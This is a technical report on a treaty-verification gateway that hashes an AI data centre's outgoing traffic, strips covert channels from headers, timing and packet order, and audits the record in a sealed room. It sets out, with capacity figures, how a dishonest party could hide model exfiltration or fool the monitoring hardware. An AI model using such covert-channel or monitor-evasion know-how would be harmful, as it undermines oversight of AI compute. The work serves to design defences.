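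Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text a hash must cover to prevent this. They take the speed of a specialised Bitcoin-mining chip, 200 trillion hashes a second, which gives 5.2 × 10^20 hashes a month. A sequence of *n* arbitrary tokens has (2 × 10^5)^*n* possible versions, so the longest sequence that the chip can exhaust in a month is

*n* = log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(2 × 10^5) ≈ 3.9 tokens.

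A thousand chips would raise this only to 4.5. But real text is more predictable than a random sequence. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the limit would be about seven. The designers therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, so users would see answers appear ten tokens at a time. Alternatively, each hash could cover about 100 frames, which users would not notice.

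The ten-token remedy looks too weak. An attacker could use a language model to try the most likely continuations first, and such models are usually far less uncertain about the next token than if they were choosing among 1,000 equally likely ones. In a different context, Cankaya cites a test in which LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, had a perplexity of about 6.5, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens. At that perplexity, typical ten-token messages would take on the order of 100 million guesses, and a month of hashing could recover messages of up to about 25 tokens. An attacker who did not know the conversation would do worse at first, but each message they decoded would help them guess the next. Covering 100 frames with each hash defeats even this attack, especially if the frames come from many unrelated answers.

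The designers point out that the attack also fails if a message contains details that the Verifier does not know, such as the time of the response. The time is weak protection, because the messages give it only to the second and the Verifier knows roughly when the hash arrived. A random request number would be much harder to guess, but it would give the Prover a place to hide data.

Longer text does not stop the Verifier from recognising a file it already has. The Verifier could hash a leaked document or a publicly available model and wait for a match. This would be easy if the tap hashed each file separately, but much harder if it cut a mixed stream at arbitrary points. This is another reason to prefer a tap that ignores content.

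### Hashing fast enough

The answers leaving the example site amount to 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, per second. *Hardware acceleration design of the SHA-3 for high throughput and low area* (Sideris, Sanida and Dasygenis, 2024) reports a circuit for SHA-3, a newer standard hash function, that processes 36.4 gigabits per second on a reconfigurable chip. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 34 gigabits per second for each such circuit, or core. Twelve cores would then handle about 410 gigabits per second and use 13 per cent of a mid-range chip that costs around $4,000. In theory, one chip could hash every answer from 100,000 accelerators.

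Hashing each token's message separately would eliminate the margin. The 256-bit version of SHA-3 processes data in blocks of 136 bytes, so a 200-byte message takes up two blocks and wastes about a quarter of the capacity. This would reduce throughput to about 300 gigabits per second, which is slightly too low. Hashing longer stretches of data avoids the waste, and the chip also has room for more cores.

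Amodo Design has tested hashing on real equipment, though not yet on a reconfigurable chip. It sent artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link to a server with a 32-core processor and tried three types of hash function. With frames of 9,000 bytes, all three kept up. With 1,500 bytes, AES-GMAC and SipHash kept up but BLAKE3 did not, and at 512 bytes or below, none did. Frames that carry a single streamed token are this small, so packing several tokens into each frame would help. Amodo also tried a specialised network processor from Nvidia, which reached only 162 gigabits per second because the data had to cross its memory twice. The company concludes that monitoring 10,000 or more links would probably require reconfigurable or custom chips.

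The two fastest functions, AES-GMAC and SipHash, are poorly suited to the SeGaDev because they use a secret key. The Prover has to recompute the hashes to check the device, so it would need the key too. With the key to AES-GMAC, a Prover could construct two messages with the same hash, send one out and show the auditors the other. Amodo sees a possible advantage in a secret key, because only the Verifier's device could produce a valid record, but that would not hold if the Prover also had the key. BLAKE3 does not depend on a secret key, but it was the slowest of the three.

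The hashes must also be long enough that two different messages are unlikely to have the same hash. Amodo recommends at least 128 bits, because at the link's maximum of 595 million packets a second, 64-bit hashes would start to repeat by accident after about nine seconds. Hashes of 128 bits prevent accidental matches, but a Prover could still search for two messages with the same hash. The search would take about 2 × 10^19 attempts, which a chip as fast as the Bitcoin miner could complete in less than two days. With the 256-bit hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the same search would take longer than the age of the universe.

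## Removing hidden signals from packet headers and timing

A payload hash commits the Prover to the contents of each packet, but a packet can also convey information through its header, timing and order. The SeGaDev leaves headers out of its hashes, so a message in a header would cross the gateway without being recorded. Payload hashes also don't capture the exact time at which a packet leaves. Packet order does affect a hash that covers many packets, and the Prover has to store that order to pass an audit. But if one customer's token left just before another's, auditors cannot tell whether this happened by chance or the Prover arranged it, because there is no correct order.

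Hidden signals can carry a lot of data. Every IPv4 packet has a 16-bit identification number, which the sender can choose fairly freely. At Cankaya and colleagues' example site, which sends up to 200 million packets a second, that field alone could carry 3.2 gigabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 42 minutes.

The Prover runs the front-end machine on the gateway's outer side, so an accomplice may be able to read a hidden signal after it has crossed only a few metres of cable. The random delays of the wider internet would blur a message hidden in timing, but they give no protection over that distance, so the gateway has to destroy the signals itself.

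### Prisoners, censors and treaty sensors

Researchers call a device that removes hidden signals an active warden, after a story in Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners plan an escape by letter, and every letter passes through a warden who will punish them for anything that looks like a secret message. According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), *On The Limits of Steganography*, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might leak more than that. Simmons had found one way, which he recalls in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The extra bits that prove a message is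 genuine could carry a hidden message instead, although this weakened the proof.

A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm, while an active warden changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe how twentieth-century postal censors deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches sent by post. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, introduced the active warden to digital cryptography with treaty verification in mind, and noted that two wardens who distrust each other could share the job.

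A warden can safely rewrite only what doesn't matter to the honest reader, and the telegram shows how hard that is to separate from what does matter in ordinary language. Internet headers are much easier because technical standards define what each field is for. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) used those definitions to build a software warden for network traffic, and concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in such structured data. No comparable definition exists for a chatbot's prose, so messages hidden in the text need a different defence.

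### Rewriting the headers

Cankaya considers the most advanced active warden so far to be the one that Xing, Kang and Chen built for *NetWarden* (2020) by reprogramming a network switch. They designed it to stop a hacked server from smuggling out an encryption key, but a Prover could use the same header fields. Most of the capacities below come from their tests, and the figure for ports comes from Cankaya and colleagues.

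| Header field | Capacity if left alone | What the warden does | Left over in NetWarden's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification number | 16 bits per packet | Replaces it with a random number | Nothing |
| Port chosen by the opening side | About 15 bits per connection | Replaces it and translates the replies | Not tested |
| Starting sequence number | 32 bits per connection | Shifts all the connection's numbers by the same amount | Nothing |
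| Acknowledgement number | 11 bits per packet | Holds partial acknowledgements until it can send a full one | Nothing |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | Removes the last digits | 2 bits per packet |

Fields that no longer serve a purpose are the simplest to handle, because the warden can set them to zero. Ports take more work. A port is a number that a machine uses to identify which of its connections a packet belongs to. The side that opens a connection typically picks its own port from the range 32,768 to 60,999. That gives 28,232 possibilities, so the choice of port can encode about 15 bits (log2(28,232) ≈ 15).

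Suppose a machine inside the data centre opens a connection to fetch a dataset and picks port 40,112. The gateway replaces this with a random number, say 51,870, and stores the pair in a table. When the dataset's server replies to port 51,870, the gateway looks up the original number, changes the port back to 40,112 and passes the packet on, so the connection works as usual. The gateway also checks that the reply comes from the port the machine contacted, since otherwise the replying side could signal through its own port number.

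Either side can open a connection, and the gateway keeps a separate table for each case. The outside party makes the free choice when a customer's request opens the connection, and the Prover's machines make it when the data centre opens the connection. Each table entry is indexed by both machines' addresses and ports.

TCP, the protocol that carries nearly all traffic in modern data centres, needs a second translation. It numbers every byte, starting from a 32-bit number that the sender picks, so that the receiver can put packets in order and notice gaps. If the sender starts at 1,000 and the gateway substitutes 5,000, the gateway must add 4,000 to every later sequence number from that sender in the connection, so byte 1,500 leaves as byte 5,500. When the receiver acknowledges everything up to 5,600, the gateway subtracts 4,000 before passing the message back, or the sender would see an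 acknowledgement for data it never sent. Cankaya and colleagues describe this for the side that opens the connection. The other side picks a starting number too, so the gateway needs a second offset for traffic in the opposite direction. For each connection, the gateway stores the ports, the offsets and whether the connection is opening, running or closing, which takes about 200 bytes of memory.

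The receive window is difficult to clean because its correct value changes constantly. This field shows how much more data a machine has room for, which varies as its memory fills and empties. NetWarden removes only the last digits, which leaves room for 2 hidden bits per packet. That is a small leak for a single hacked server, but at 200 million packets per second it comes to as much as 400 megabits per second, or one terabyte in under six hours.

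A treaty gateway would probably have to write a fixed window into every packet and store any data that the receiver cannot yet accept. This may slow a chatbot site only modestly, because the window in outgoing packets limits only how fast prompts and files come in. In one test of NetWarden, a long file transfer lost 40 per cent of its speed when NetWarden reduced the window without compensating. With ordinary web and file servers, where the receiver's memory was not the bottleneck, transfers took only 0.2 to 1.7 per cent longer.

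### Random numbers that neither side chooses

As with encryption keys, filling in the rewritten fields by a fixed rule, such as starting every connection's sequence numbers at zero, would leave no room for a hidden message but would make the values predictable. An outsider could then easily hijack a connection by inserting forged packets, because a machine accepts a packet as part of a conversation if its addresses, ports and sequence numbers fit. Fixed values are fine for padding, but ports and starting sequence numbers have to be unpredictable.

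Whoever supplies the random numbers could hide a message in them. If the Prover supplied them, the hidden channel would move from the servers to the Prover's random-number generator. If the Verifier did, its device could use the same fields to leak the Prover's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a coin-flip protocol, in which each party provides one number-generating device.

Take a four-bit number as an example:

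1. **Commit.** The Prover's device picks 1011 and the Verifier's picks 0110. Each sends the other a hash of its number joined to a long random string.
2. **Reveal.** Once both hashes have arrived, each device sends its number and its string. The other hashes them and checks the result against the commitment.
3. **Combine.** Both devices apply XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Here 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101, and the gateway uses 1101.

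The long random string is necessary because there are only sixteen four-bit numbers, so either side could otherwise hash all sixteen and find the other's choice by comparing the results with its commitment. With the string included, a Prover who wanted the result to be 0000 would have to guess the Verifier's 0110 before committing. If at least one device picks at random, all sixteen results are equally likely.

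A weakness remains in the second step because the device that reveals last can work out the result before the other does, and could fake a breakdown to avoid an unfavourable result. Desmedt noted in 1988 that a sender can similarly always convey one bit by making a procedure halt, but that the warden sees the halt and can respond. The devices in the SeGaDev generate long lists of numbers at once, so a fake breakdown would discard a whole list, which makes it a clumsy way to influence any single number.

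The gateway uses the numbers strictly in the order of the list, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. Both parties can check through optical splitters that the gateway used the right ones. But because the list is made in advance, the Prover knows which number comes next. Nothing limits what the Prover sends into the data centre, so it could pass the list to its servers, and a server that knew the next number could influence which connection received it. It might be safer to exchange commitments in advance but reveal each number only after the connection request has reached the gateway, though opening a connection would then take slightly longer.

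### Holding packets to a schedule

Cleaning packet headers does not remove signals hidden in packet timing. In NetWarden's tests without any defence, a nearby receiver could decode more than 80 per cent of a message when the sender varied the gaps between packets by more than 20 microseconds, and almost all of it when the variation exceeded 400 microseconds.

Re-timing, which Cankaya and colleagues draw from *Delay Normalization Technique to Disrupt Covert Timing Channels Using Active Warden* (2025), removes signals hidden in the gaps between packets. The gateway collects packets for a fixed window of time, then releases them on its own schedule at the full speed of the link. It also sends out a new light signal, which removes any message hidden in the brightness or shape of the old one. Holding ten milliseconds of traffic from a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 125 megabytes of ordinary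 memory, which is a modest amount.

What survives is the number of packets in each window. With packets of 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, a full window holds

(100 × 10^9 bits per second × 0.01 seconds) / 1,600 bits = 625,000 packets.

A sender who can choose any number of packets up to 625,000 conveys log2(625,000), or about 19 bits, in each window. At 100 windows a second, the channel carries about 1,900 bits per second, or 20 megabytes a day. Sending a one-terabyte model would take around 130 years, but the channel could carry the text of perhaps twenty books in a day. Allowing for headers would lower the maximum number of packets, but even halving it would remove only one bit per window.

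The length of the window matters more. With a 1-millisecond window, the same link would leak about 16,000 bits per second through its packet counts, and with a 100-millisecond window only about 230. Longer windows are safer but make users wait longer.

### The order of packets

The order of packets is a much bigger problem. Ten packets can leave in 10! (about 3.6 million) different orders, so their order can convey nearly 22 bits (log2(10!)), which is more than the count of 625,000 packets can convey.

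Cankaya and colleagues call order the dominant channel but put no number on it. Their other figures allow an upper bound:

log2(625,000!) ≈ 625,000 × (log2(625,000) − log2(*e*)) ≈ 11.1 million bits per window.

That is about 1.1 gigabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in two hours. It is an upper bound because it assumes that the link is full and the packets can be sent in any order. Packets within one TCP connection have a natural order, and shuffling them would look odd. But even if the window contained 1,000 connections with 625 packets each, and every connection kept its own packets in order, the way the connections were interleaved could still convey about 6.2 million bits.

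Most earlier research on covert channels dealt with a sender that has a single stream of packets, where this problem hardly arises, but a Prover controls every stream that leaves the building.

To remove both freedoms, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets for each connection in every window, always in the same order, with the packets of connection 1 first, then those of connection 2, and so on. If a connection had nothing to send, the gateway would fill its place with padding.

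This delays packets by about 10 milliseconds on average, because each may wait up to 10 milliseconds for its window to close and up to another 10 for its turn in the next window.

Padding adds more overhead. If each answer has its own connection and produces a token every 30 milliseconds, it fills only one window in three. Sending a packet in every window would then triple the traffic, from 320 to 960 gigabits per second for 100,000 accelerators. A 30-millisecond window would avoid most of the padding but could delay a token by up to 60 milliseconds. Models also generate tokens at different speeds, so a fixed number of packets per window either slows down the fastest models or wastes capacity on the rest.

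The designers seem too optimistic in expecting that, after this treatment, the only signal left in the timing will come from when connections open and close. That would be true for an eavesdropper who couldn't tell padding from data, which is the assumption behind systems such as *NetShaper*, which shapes traffic to hide its sizes and timing. But here the Prover runs the receiving machine, which has to separate the padding from the data to discard it, so the Prover can see which places held real tokens. The pattern of full and empty places could convey up to one bit per place, or at most about 600 megabits per second with six million answers in progress and 100 windows a second.

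The gateway could close most of this gap by storing several tokens of each answer before sending any, then releasing them at a steady pace. If the stored tokens ran out before the answer was complete, the gateway would count it as a fault, and the auditors could investigate any connection with too many faults. Users would wait a little longer for the first word.

### What the tests cover

NetWarden is strong evidence that header rewriting can keep up with a data centre's traffic. It runs on a switch with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second each. With the defences running, a port handled 99.98 gigabits per second, with 3 to 101 nanoseconds of extra delay.

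The evidence on timing is weaker. NetWarden's defence reduced the receiver's decoding accuracy to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. But the switch cannot delay packets, so it passed suspicious ones to an ordinary server, which began to lose packets above 4.5 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues write that engineers have built and tested both header cleaning and re-timing at more than 100 gigabits per second. Xing and colleagues' results support this only for headers.

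A slow server was enough for NetWarden because it re-timed only suspicious-looking connections, which it identified by comparing the gaps between packets with a sample of traffic known to be innocent. A treaty gateway has no such sample, since the Prover could have been hiding messages from the first day. *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026) found that existing detectors do not work reliably across different applications and types of signal, and in some cases raise many false alarms. The SeGaDev avoids the need for detection by re-timing all traffic, but its packet store must then handle the full 320 gigabits per second, about 70 times what NetWarden's server managed. That server was limited by the software that copied packets into it, and used fewer than four of its 24 processor cores. Xing and colleagues point to a faster method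 that has reached 34 gigabits per second.

Delaying packets also slows TCP, because a sender speeds up only as acknowledgements return. In NetWarden's tests, a long transfer lost 25 per cent of its speed. The warden recovered nearly all of this by acknowledging packets before the real receiver did, though it then had to keep copies in case any were lost. The slowdown would hardly matter for a streamed chatbot answer, which needs little bandwidth, but it would matter for large files.

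A gateway is also limited by how many new connections it can register each second. NetWarden could register 1,200, close to the 1,000 requests a second in an example from Cankaya and colleagues. A large site that gave each answer its own connection would need far more. Xing and colleagues also tried to overwhelm their own device by flooding its connection table, and it withstood this by limiting how many connections each address could open. A Prover might try the same attack, hoping that an overloaded gateway would let packets through uncleaned, so the gateway should drop any packets it cannot process.

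The SeGaDev designers' simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, about one 2,500th of the speed of a single 100-gigabit link, and they say the design still needs empirical validation. They argue that better software would close the gap, since one ordinary server in Google's Espresso system can process 37 gigabits per second. At that rate, nine servers could carry the example site's answers. But Espresso's servers forward packets as soon as they can, whereas a gateway has to hold every packet and release it in a set place at a set time.

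NetWarden's switch would probably not satisfy two rival states, because its designers assumed that everyone trusts the device. Cankaya expects a treaty to require a version on a reconfigurable chip, which is harder to sabotage during manufacture, but that version does not exist yet. The SeGaDev's additions, including random numbers from a coin flip and a fixed packet order across all connections, have not gone beyond design and simulation.

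## Letting two rivals rely on the same device

A gateway reads a data centre's decrypted traffic and reports on it to the Prover's rival, the Verifier, so neither party would accept a gateway that the other had built alone. The Verifier might design it to copy customers' data and business secrets into its reports, and the Prover might design it to record a harmless chatbot answer when the data leaving was actually a secretly trained model.

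Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with the instruments they use on warheads. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that such an instrument needs both certification, which assures the host that it leaks nothing, and authentication, which assures the inspector that its results are true. These are hard to combine because the inspector may want to take the instrument apart after using it, and the host does not want a rival examining equipment that has handled its secrets.

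Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one simple, open-source design, which the parties would vet and perhaps develop together. They would then agree on what the device should do, but would still need to know whether the chips delivered to the site match the design.

### Hidden changes to chips

Most companies that design chips send the plans to a separate factory. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied what one dishonest employee with access to those plans could do by swapping standard cells, the ready-made logic circuits that designers assemble into a chip. They analysed published electron-microscope images of four chips made with 90- to 28-nanometre processes. Every chip had cells that looked the same in the images but did opposite things, such as one that passes on a signal and one that inverts it. The 28-nanometre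 chip was the most vulnerable. Using such pairs, the team designed a backdoor for an open-source processor that would give an ordinary program an administrator's powers and would not show up in images of this kind.

Designers can avoid the lookalike cells, and more expensive imaging could tell some of them apart. But high-resolution inspection usually destroys the chip, so the parties can examine only a sample and must install a chip in the gateway that nobody has opened.

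Some attacks leave the layout unchanged. Cankaya cites researchers who altered only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral authorities to help carry them out. Reconfigurable chips make sabotage harder because the factory does not know which circuit the buyer will load, though Cankaya and colleagues note exceptions, such as the fixed locations of a chip's input and output connections.

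Arms-control researchers have struggled with this for much longer. Since the early 1990s they have tried to build instruments that measure a warhead's radiation and display only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser found that after almost thirty years none had satisfied both host and inspector, fundamentally because the two sides could not trust the electronics. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, a 1970s design, has only about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit. It is also implausible that anyone making chips forty years ago planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

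Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) went further in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, using about 500 separate electrical components, each large enough to check by X-ray. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. The team concedes that someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and leaves the rules for certifying the equipment to future work.

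A whole gateway can't be that simple. The Apple could record at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, at eight bits each, whereas the example site in the SeGaDev paper sends up to 200 million packets a second, at about 1,600 bits each. But the designers can keep the parts that both sides have to trust very simple.

### Each side checks the other's devices

In the SeGaDev, each party relies on its own processors, and passive splitters let the other party see what those processors send. After the warden has cleaned the headers of a group of outgoing packets, the Verifier receives their hash in four steps:

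1. **Hash.** The Verifier's hash processor hashes the payloads and sends out the result.
2. **Re-send.** A re-timing stage controlled by the Prover receives the hash as light, turns it into electrical bits and sends it on as new light, on its own schedule.
3. **Copy.** Splitters on the outgoing fibre give one copy to the Prover and another to the Verifier's hash processor. The rest of the light continues to the Verifier's receiver.
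4. **Compare.** The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results. The hash processor checks that the re-timing stage passed on what it received.

| Part | Who relies on it | What someone could attempt | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | Mainly the Verifier | Either party rigs it to put a message in the header fields it rewrites | The fields differ from the random numbers that the parties generated by coin flip |
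| Hash processor | The Verifier | The Verifier builds it to send secrets in place of hashes | The hashes differ from the Prover's own |
| Re-timing stage | The Prover | The Prover builds it to replace or drop incriminating hashes | The hash processor's copy differs from what it sent |
| Splitters | Both | Either party swaps one for a device with hidden electronics | An inspector finds the electronics |
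| Data diodes | Both | Either party sends a signal the wrong way | A splitter on the link picks up light going backwards |

The Prover can check the hash processor this strictly because each piece of traffic has only one correct hash, so an honest device has only one possible output. Cankaya wants the taps to sign their hashes so that no one can forge them in transit, but signatures could weaken this check. The Prover can't recompute a signature without the Verifier's secret key, and many signature schemes include a random number that could hide a message. Simmons found this kind of hidden channel in the planned treaty sensors. A scheme that permits only one valid signature for each hash would close the channel.

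With a splitter alone, the Prover can detect a theft only after it has begun. If the example site's gateway produced one hash for every 150 packets, it would send the Verifier about 1.3 million hashes, or 43 megabytes, a second. A rogue hash processor could send out 43 megabytes of secrets every second until the Prover noticed and cut the link. The re-timing stage could prevent this by holding each hash until the Prover's own result matched. Cankaya proposes a similar rule for the auditing environment, which would release a verdict only after all the parties' devices agreed on it.

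A correct hash can still carry a hidden message in its timing or in the wavelength of the light. The re-timing stage removes both kinds of hidden message, much as the warden does for the data centre's own traffic, but here it protects the Prover from the Verifier. Because the Prover controls this stage, it could try to replace the hash of a stolen model with the hash of a harmless file. The Verifier's processor needs its own copy of the output to catch this.

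Data diodes stop anyone from sending instructions back along the fibre, for example to switch the hash processor into a hidden mode. One type, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, but it is designed for particular wavelengths. For links where blocking return signals matters most, Cankaya would also leave out the laser at the receiving end and the light detector at the sending end. The Prover could then use splitters to watch for light going the wrong way.

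The Verifier also has to worry about the Prover tampering with the hash processor, which sits in the Prover's building. Cankaya would ideally use several processors from different supply chains and compare their results. The Prover would then have to make all of them produce the same false hashes, while evading the guards and cameras.

The most relevant prototype Cankaya found for this kind of checking is TrustGuard, which puts a small checker between an untrusted processor and the outside world and releases only results the checker has confirmed. The checker's circuit is described in 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to verify mathematically. However, TrustGuard is designed for a checker that everyone trusts, so it does not test whether two rivals can check each other.

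### How much rests on physics

Cankaya and colleagues argue that their design bases trust on the physics of splitting and isolating light rather than on the integrity of any single device. This is largely true of the parts that the two sides share. The simplest splitter is just fused glass fibres, with no logic that could help either party cheat, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya and colleagues suggest making these parts easy to swap, so that either party can take one to a laboratory without warning. But the inspections have to continue for as long as the agreement lasts, because a splitter could be replaced after an inspector approves it.

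The devices that receive the light still contain chips, because a high-speed optical receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. Each party must be able to trust its own processor. Cankaya treats any chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home, and says that securing such processors even for one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Few countries could meet that standard. A smaller state would probably have to rely on an ally's hardware. If both parties bought chips from the same factory, one hidden flaw could defeat both sets of checks.

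A rogue processor can also leak information by failing on purpose. If the re-timing stage blocks every wrong hash, the Verifier's device could deliberately produce one, and the resulting gap would give the Verifier one bit of information, such as whether a certain name had appeared in the traffic. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate when the device exceeds it.

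One bit per fault is an underestimate if the Verifier can see which hash is missing. At 1.3 million hashes a second, the device has about 1.15 × 10^11 hashes to choose from each day, so a single gap could convey

log2(1.15 × 10^11) ≈ 37 bits.

Seven faults on seven different days could then reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Hardware that fails once a week would not look suspicious, so the limit would have to be very low, or the Prover would have to conceal exactly when each fault occurred.

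It is also unclear how the Verifier's processor should raise an alarm. If the re-timing stage swaps a hash, the processor will detect it, but its link to the Verifier runs through that stage. A separate alarm line would give a rogue processor another way to leak secrets, so the Prover would want to control it too. Signed hashes might help, because the Prover could not forge them and the processor could raise the alarm by no longer sending them. But the Prover could blame the missing hashes on a breakdown. Cankaya lists the alarm channel as an open question.

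Another design would expose less of the Prover's data to the Verifier's equipment. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system in which, as with the SeGaDev, neither party has to trust the other's hardware. The Verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic, so it doesn't need to handle the Prover's readable data. The SeGaDev's commitments cover encrypted traffic only where a data centre encrypts its internal links.

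### Verification inside the chip

The main alternative is to use security features in the AI chips themselves. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the technology behind confidential computing, isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs a report with a secret key from the manufacturer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that such a report can show that a particular program started unaltered on a genuine chip. An auditor who had reviewed the program could then establish, for example, that it passed every prompt through a safety filter. A gateway's hashes can't show this until someone examines the data behind them.

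TEEs are also much closer to deployment. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them for private AI services, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, supports them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but a version fit for a treaty would also need extensive security testing.

A TEE's report covers only one program on the machine. The operator could start a second virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer on the same hardware, and run an undeclared model there. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator secretly diverted 1 per cent of this capacity, it would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in less than four months. A gateway would record only what the second machine sent out.

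TEEs have also had many security flaws. Their designers originally wanted to stop hostile software, but a Prover under a treaty owns the chips and can attach equipment to the wires between a processor and its memory to extract keys. Attacks such as Spectre and Foreshadow exploited the shortcuts that processors take to save time, and let other programs read protected memory. Plundervolt changed a processor's voltage to cause errors that revealed its keys. The security company Trail of Bits stressed in an audit of WhatsApp's system that if the chip's report leaves out some of the program's settings, an operator can change how the program behaves without changing the report.

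Gloria Z thinks that engineers can fix most of these flaws, and that the biggest unsolved problem is who controls the keys. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports about programs that never ran, even without the chip. For most TEEs, the American companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia have this power. A Chinese Verifier would have to believe that the US government could not pressure these companies into helping it cheat. The SeGaDev avoids this dependence because each party can rely on its own processors.

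Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a more ambitious proposal. A secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would check or restrict what the chip does, under rules that the parties could update. If it worked, it could prevent a forbidden computation from running, which a gateway cannot do. But rivals would again have to trust that nobody had secretly altered the processor during manufacture. New AI hardware also takes years to develop. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026 and hopes to support working prototypes later.

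A Verifier could also combine a gateway with TEEs. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which all traffic passes through a gateway in encrypted form, an auditor picks packets at random, and the Prover repeats the work that produced them, possibly inside a TEE. A Prover who forged a chip's report would then also need to explain the packets the gateway recorded.

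## Auditing the record after the fact

The Verifier's archive of hashes proves little until the Prover has to produce the data behind some of them. Cankaya and colleagues designed the SeGaDev to collect the record and left its examination to a separate facility, the auditing environment. Cankaya's system overview gives the most detailed description of this facility, but nobody has built one.

### One challenge from start to finish

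Suppose the Verifier is reviewing last month's hashes and picks one from three o'clock on a Tuesday morning.

1. The Verifier sends the chosen hash into the auditing environment over a one-way link. The Prover watches the link to check that nothing comes back along it.
2. The Prover looks up the hash in its manifest. It supplies the matching traffic, the customers' prompts, the model, and details of the hardware and software that ran it.
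3. Several separate computers, each of which a different party trusts, hash the traffic again. If the result matches, they reassemble the packets into complete answers and compare these with the manifest.
4. Each computer replays the work, which means running the declared model again on the same prompts to see whether it gives the recorded answers.
5. Each computer screens the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model was on the approved list and that nobody used it for fraud.
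6. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. The agreed verdict goes out over a link that both parties can watch. If all is well, it may contain only the challenged hash. If not, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The Verifier never sees the customers' text or the model. It can challenge the same hash again with better screening software for as long as the Prover has to keep the data, so a Prover with something to hide also has to evade software developed during that time.

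### Three systems in a sealed room

Cankaya proposes placing at least three small computer clusters inside the Prover's data centre, one for the Prover, one for the Verifier and one for a third party. They would have no connection to any network, and optical splitters would give each cluster an identical copy of everything that comes in. The clusters should have different suppliers, chips and software, so that a single hidden flaw can't corrupt them all. They must still produce identical verdicts despite these differences, which is another reason to keep the verdicts very short.

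Cankaya cites two research systems that implemented parts of this approach. N-Variant Systems ran different versions of one program and withheld the output until their outputs matched. SAFER PATH was designed to compute safely on a mix of possibly sabotaged processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

The environment needs stricter security than the rest of the data centre. A very slow leak from the Prover's AI chips may be tolerable, but the Verifier's computers in the sealed room handle models and customers' data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya thinks extreme precautions would be practical because the whole environment might fit in three server racks. The Prover would probably insist on wiping or destroying the Verifier's machines before anyone took them away.

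The number of these rooms is not settled. If every data centre had one, the Prover's secrets would never have to leave the site, but each room is another place they could leak from. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the Prover would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya also leaves open how to supply power safely and who should build the device that feeds in data before the splitters copy it.

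### Pass or fail in nuclear inspections

The closest precedent for a machine that examines secrets and reveals almost nothing is the information barrier, a pass-or-fail instrument for checking nuclear warheads. One such system, CIVET, analyses readings from a radiation detector. It runs software that both sides developed together on simple hardware that both can inspect, and it shows the inspectors only a pass or fail. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to perform a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

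These systems support the idea of releasing only a verdict. They are weaker evidence that an auditing environment would work, because such an environment has to run whole language models and accept new screening programs. Even the nuclear instruments, which are much simpler, never satisfied both sides. Cankaya hopes to avoid this impasse by using separate machines.

An auditing environment would also issue thousands of verdicts a day. If the Verifier could secretly choose them, 3,000 passes and fails would carry 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. Comparing verdicts between machines prevents this only if the Prover has approved the screening program. Otherwise the Verifier could submit a program that fails any answer containing a certain name, and all three systems would correctly return the same verdict. Cankaya suggests that a small trusted computer could check that both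 parties have signed each program before it runs.

### Fast hardware that never sees the answer

Replaying a large language model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to prove free of sabotage. Cankaya therefore divides each party's system in two. The "instructor" is a small computer, simple enough to verify mathematically, that hands out the work and compares the results. The "executor" consists of ordinary AI chips that do the heavy calculation, and nobody has to trust it.

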